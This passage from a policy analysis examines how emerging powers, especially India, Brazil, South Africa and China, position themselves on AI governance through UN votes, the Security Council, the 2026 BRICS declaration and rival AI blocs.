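The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation argued that the UN was overreaching. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China, Russia and many developing countries. The other 74 UN members abstained or did not vote.

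The panel's mandate is to produce assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. India's ambassador was therefore asking it to follow a rule everyone had already accepted when he urged it in June to avoid "policy prescription". The panel could still matter to an AI risk agreement. If its experts concluded that a certain capability was dangerous, Brazil or Indonesia could cite them without appearing to repeat an American or Chinese position.

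Governments held the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Every UN member can attend, which suits countries that want a voice, but the format is poorly suited to bargaining because nobody has to make an offer and the chairs summarize the discussion rather than negotiate a treaty. Poor countries also have trouble sending people who can follow the technical arguments. Zambia gave this reason in November for abstaining on a resolution about the UN's AI work. It wanted secure funding so that developing countries could take a real part in the second dialogue.

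The Security Council, which discussed AI safety in September 2026, has much more power because it can bind every UN member. Pakistan and Congo had seats that year, but India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia did not. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so seven elected members could block one together, but no single emerging power could.

The UN Security Council has bound India over its objections before. In 2004, resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. India, which was not then on the Council, complained that the Council was acting as a legislature and said it would not accept duties from treaties it had not joined. It nevertheless passed a law the next year to control such weapons and related exports. Obeying was easy because Indian leaders already wanted to keep these weapons from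 terrorists. An order to stop training large models would be far harder to accept. Still, if the United States and China agreed on a limit and the other permanent members accepted it, they could use the Council to impose it without India's signature.

### How India votes

India's votes on military AI in the General Assembly's disarmament committee show how it responds when other countries propose a specific text. The committee sends its resolutions to the full Assembly.

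| Subject | Year | India's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | In favour, abstaining on one paragraph |
| AI in the military domain | 2025 | In favour, abstaining on two paragraphs |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 2025 | Abstained |

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human decisions. India was one of a handful of states that opposed the first resolution on them in 2023, because it wanted the subject kept in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty whose members decide by consensus. Two years later it voted in favour. In its explanation of that vote, India thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns but still called the CCW the right forum (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)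 Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2025).

This is the clearest case of other countries winning India over on an AI text, which they did by redrafting it. However, they gave up little of substance. The resolution banned nothing, and India kept its preferred forum, where it can block a treaty. Such resolutions already have very broad support, with 163 states backing one of them (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). India's change of mind therefore helped the sponsors, but they did not need it.

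While India moved towards the majority, the United States went from voting for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, to voting against in 2025, along with Russia.

The abstentions on separate paragraphs concern which law should apply in war. In its explanation of vote on military AI, India accepts that international humanitarian law governs armed conflict, but not that human rights law also creates obligations there, including for AI (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures*, 2025). The distinction has practical consequences because human rights law generally restricts killing more tightly, and India has used its army against insurgents for decades. India also said human rights law was outside the committee's subject.

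Mexico introduced the resolution on AI in nuclear command, and Brazil co-sponsored it. Both countries belong to the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. They asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of systems that neither country has. A large majority voted in favor, but the United States and Russia voted against.

India already says that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, yet it abstained on the resolution. It argued that governments do not share an understanding of the main concepts and that AI might improve nuclear command (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Nuclear Weapons Cluster*, 2025). A better warning system could reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. But India is also one of the few states to which the resolution would apply, and it was less willing than Brazil to accept outside advice,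 which for India would concern its own arsenal.

India's objection that a technology "as a whole, should not be stigmatized" could also matter for frontier AI. An Indian diplomat might see a cap on all large training runs as stigmatizing the technology itself, because it would apply regardless of what a company intends to build. Rules on particular capabilities or uses would be easier to defend in Delhi.

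The same statement gives a better clue to what India would want from inspectors. It discusses a resolution on a proposed group of scientific and technical experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. India voted in favour but asked for separate votes on four paragraphs. It wanted the group to answer to the Conference on Disarmament, consist of government experts and work by consensus. It also thought the programme of work was too detailed. An AI inspectorate built on these lines would reassure India, but any member could block a finding, including a country whose laboratory was under suspicion.

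India often follows part of a treaty without joining it. In 2025 it abstained on resolutions supporting the landmine ban and the Arms Trade Treaty. It said that all the mines it makes are detectable, that it does not export them, and that it attends meetings of the landmine treaty as an observer. It also said that its own export controls meet the aims of the Arms Trade Treaty. An AI treaty could use this habit by letting non-members observe meetings, file incident reports and follow technical standards. Members would get some information from them but would have no right to check it.

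In October 2026 India again told the disarmament committee that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the Marathi newspaper Pudhari (2026) reported that it also expressed concern about AI in command systems. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports that a month later the committee approved a text on conventional weapons by 180 votes to two. Pakistan and Belarus had proposed the text, and India cited cross-border security in opposing it. Although the vote did not concern AI, it suggests that the embarrassment of being outnumbered alone would not persuade India to sign an AI agreement, particularly one that Pakistan supported.

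### The BRICS declaration and South Africa's proposal

The BRICS group includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and several newer members, among them Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. In a July 2025 statement, they had already called for AI governance with the UN "at its core" and warned that a growing number of separate initiatives could widen the "legitimacy gap" in digital governance.

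The 2026 declaration is strongest on representation. In the text published by El Ciudadano as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders asked for "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decisions. They also affirmed sovereign equality, consensus and respect for different "development pathways". These principles are not specific to AI, but together they would make it hard for BRICS to endorse a limit on AI written by the United States and China.

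The leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, which is the only point about AI that Zhang (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. They also called for international cooperation to keep AI safe, secure, inclusive and reliable, according to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). Almost any government could sign that, including ones that disagree completely about whether to slow AI development.

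President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa went further, proposing in his speech that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI (Xinhua, *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework*, 2026). He wanted it backed by human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and "progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases". He also asked for investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. Metelerkamp (2026), in *Ramaphosa urges caution on AI advancements, echoing developers*, compared his remarks with recent calls from AI executives for a slowdown.

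This is the most detailed proposal for reducing severe AI risks that any emerging power's leader has made. MK's complaint that BRICS missed the laboratories' warning is fair for the group as a whole but not for South Africa. Ramaphosa did not propose a compute threshold or a pause, but his safeguards, like those in MK's plan, would apply first to American and Chinese companies and come with help for developing countries. He left hard questions open, such as who would pay and whether evaluators could enter a Chinese laboratory.

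China will strongly influence whether it leads to anything, because China takes over the BRICS presidency in 2027. South Africa has tried to stay on good terms with Beijing. Patel (2026) reports in *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* that Ramaphosa supported a Chinese AI plan for the group at the same summit. A mechanism that examined only American models would have little credibility outside the United States, so China's first serious test would be opening its own companies to the evaluators.

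BRICS can do little without unanimity. According to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026), members had to negotiate differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates over conflict in West Asia before they could adopt the declaration. A similar dispute, unrelated to AI, could block an evaluation mechanism.

### China's AI organisation

In 2025, less than a month after BRICS leaders warned about competing initiatives, China's Premier Li Qiang proposed another initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. China launched it a year later and said its purpose was to help countries cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap in access to AI and coordinate their rules.

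For a country that cannot build frontier models, membership looks useful and not very burdensome. Many governments need the application centres and weather forecasts Xi has promised more than they need another set of principles. Any standards the organisation later adopted for testing or incident reporting would reach some countries that an American-led group would not. But the members with the least AI of their own would depend on China for much of what they received, so they might hesitate to question the safety of Chinese models.

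India has not joined the Chinese organisation. One likely reason is its membership of Pax Silica, because Washington might regard the organisation as one of the "duplicative initiatives" in its draft letter. India also has a border dispute with China and little reason to strengthen a body in which Beijing has the most influence. The two countries are also rivals to some degree, since India has used its AI summit to present itself as a leader of the Global South and would gain nothing by accepting a lesser role than China's.

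Only 29 of the UN's 193 members (15 per cent) founded the organisation. Pax Silica has 24 signatories, and even if every EU country is counted separately, most states belong to neither bloc. That could leave room for an agreement open to both blocs. It could also mean that many small countries are waiting to see which bloc offers more.

### Agreement on access, division on almost everything else

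The emerging powers have been united in asking for access, training and a voice. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on building capacity in developing countries, both by consensus. Consensus was easy because neither resolution required any country to spend money or stop doing anything. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported that by September 2026, AI came up in more speeches to the Assembly than climate change or human rights.

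Unity among emerging powers broke down in November 2026. Russia asked the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, to affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI for development and to address support for the panel and the dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Mexico voted in favour, Paraguay voted against, and Zambia abstained. The committee approved a resolution on trade and development the same day by 134 votes to three, so at least 55 governments that voted for the trade text did not vote for the AI one.

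| Text | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 |
| Russia's AI draft, November 2026 | 79 | 57 |
| Trade and development, November 2026 | 134 | 3 |

Those 55 did not necessarily oppose the draft's ideas. Most would presumably agree with a Russian diplomat, quoted by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026), that AI should not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies. But Russia sponsored the draft, and its war in Ukraine made any Russian text suspect to some governments. The European Union and Canada objected mainly to the draft's effect on existing UN procedures, and even Mexico added a request to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Developing countries had common interests but split once they had to choose whose text to support.

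Emerging powers' interests also differ on more contentious subjects. India wants to keep its nuclear weapons, while Mexico, Brazil and South Africa want nuclear-armed states to disarm. South Africa welcomes Chinese leadership in AI, which India would rather avoid. On limits for frontier AI, South Africa's President Ramaphosa wants safeguards that become stricter as capability increases, Nigeria's vice president warned against paranoia, and the Indian government has not called for a slowdown. None of these countries has yet had to vote on a training cap.

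The United States has obstructed AI diplomacy more often than India has. Since early 2025 it has refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against appointing the UN panel's members, the resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command, and the Russian draft. India has opposed or avoided some AI texts, but it signed all four summit declarations and moved towards the majority position on autonomous weapons. These votes offer little evidence that the Global South is the main obstacle to AI diplomacy.

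American opposition did not stop the UN from adopting any of these resolutions, but it can make the work that follows much weaker, because the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies and is one of the UN's largest funders. According to Zhang, BRICS leaders in New Delhi deplored the deliberate withholding of required contributions to international institutions. The scientific panel can study frontier models without American approval, but it will learn much more if American companies give its experts access.

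None of these disagreements would prevent a common rule on incident reports. India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa together have about 2.1 billion people, roughly a quarter of the world's population. If all five required AI companies to report serious incidents on the same form, a company that refused would risk losing access to all five markets. The countries would not have to agree on nuclear weapons or China, and the United States could not veto the rule. Each could pass its own law, but South Africa, with 64 million people, would gain far more from the shared rule than India, which could demand the reports by itself.
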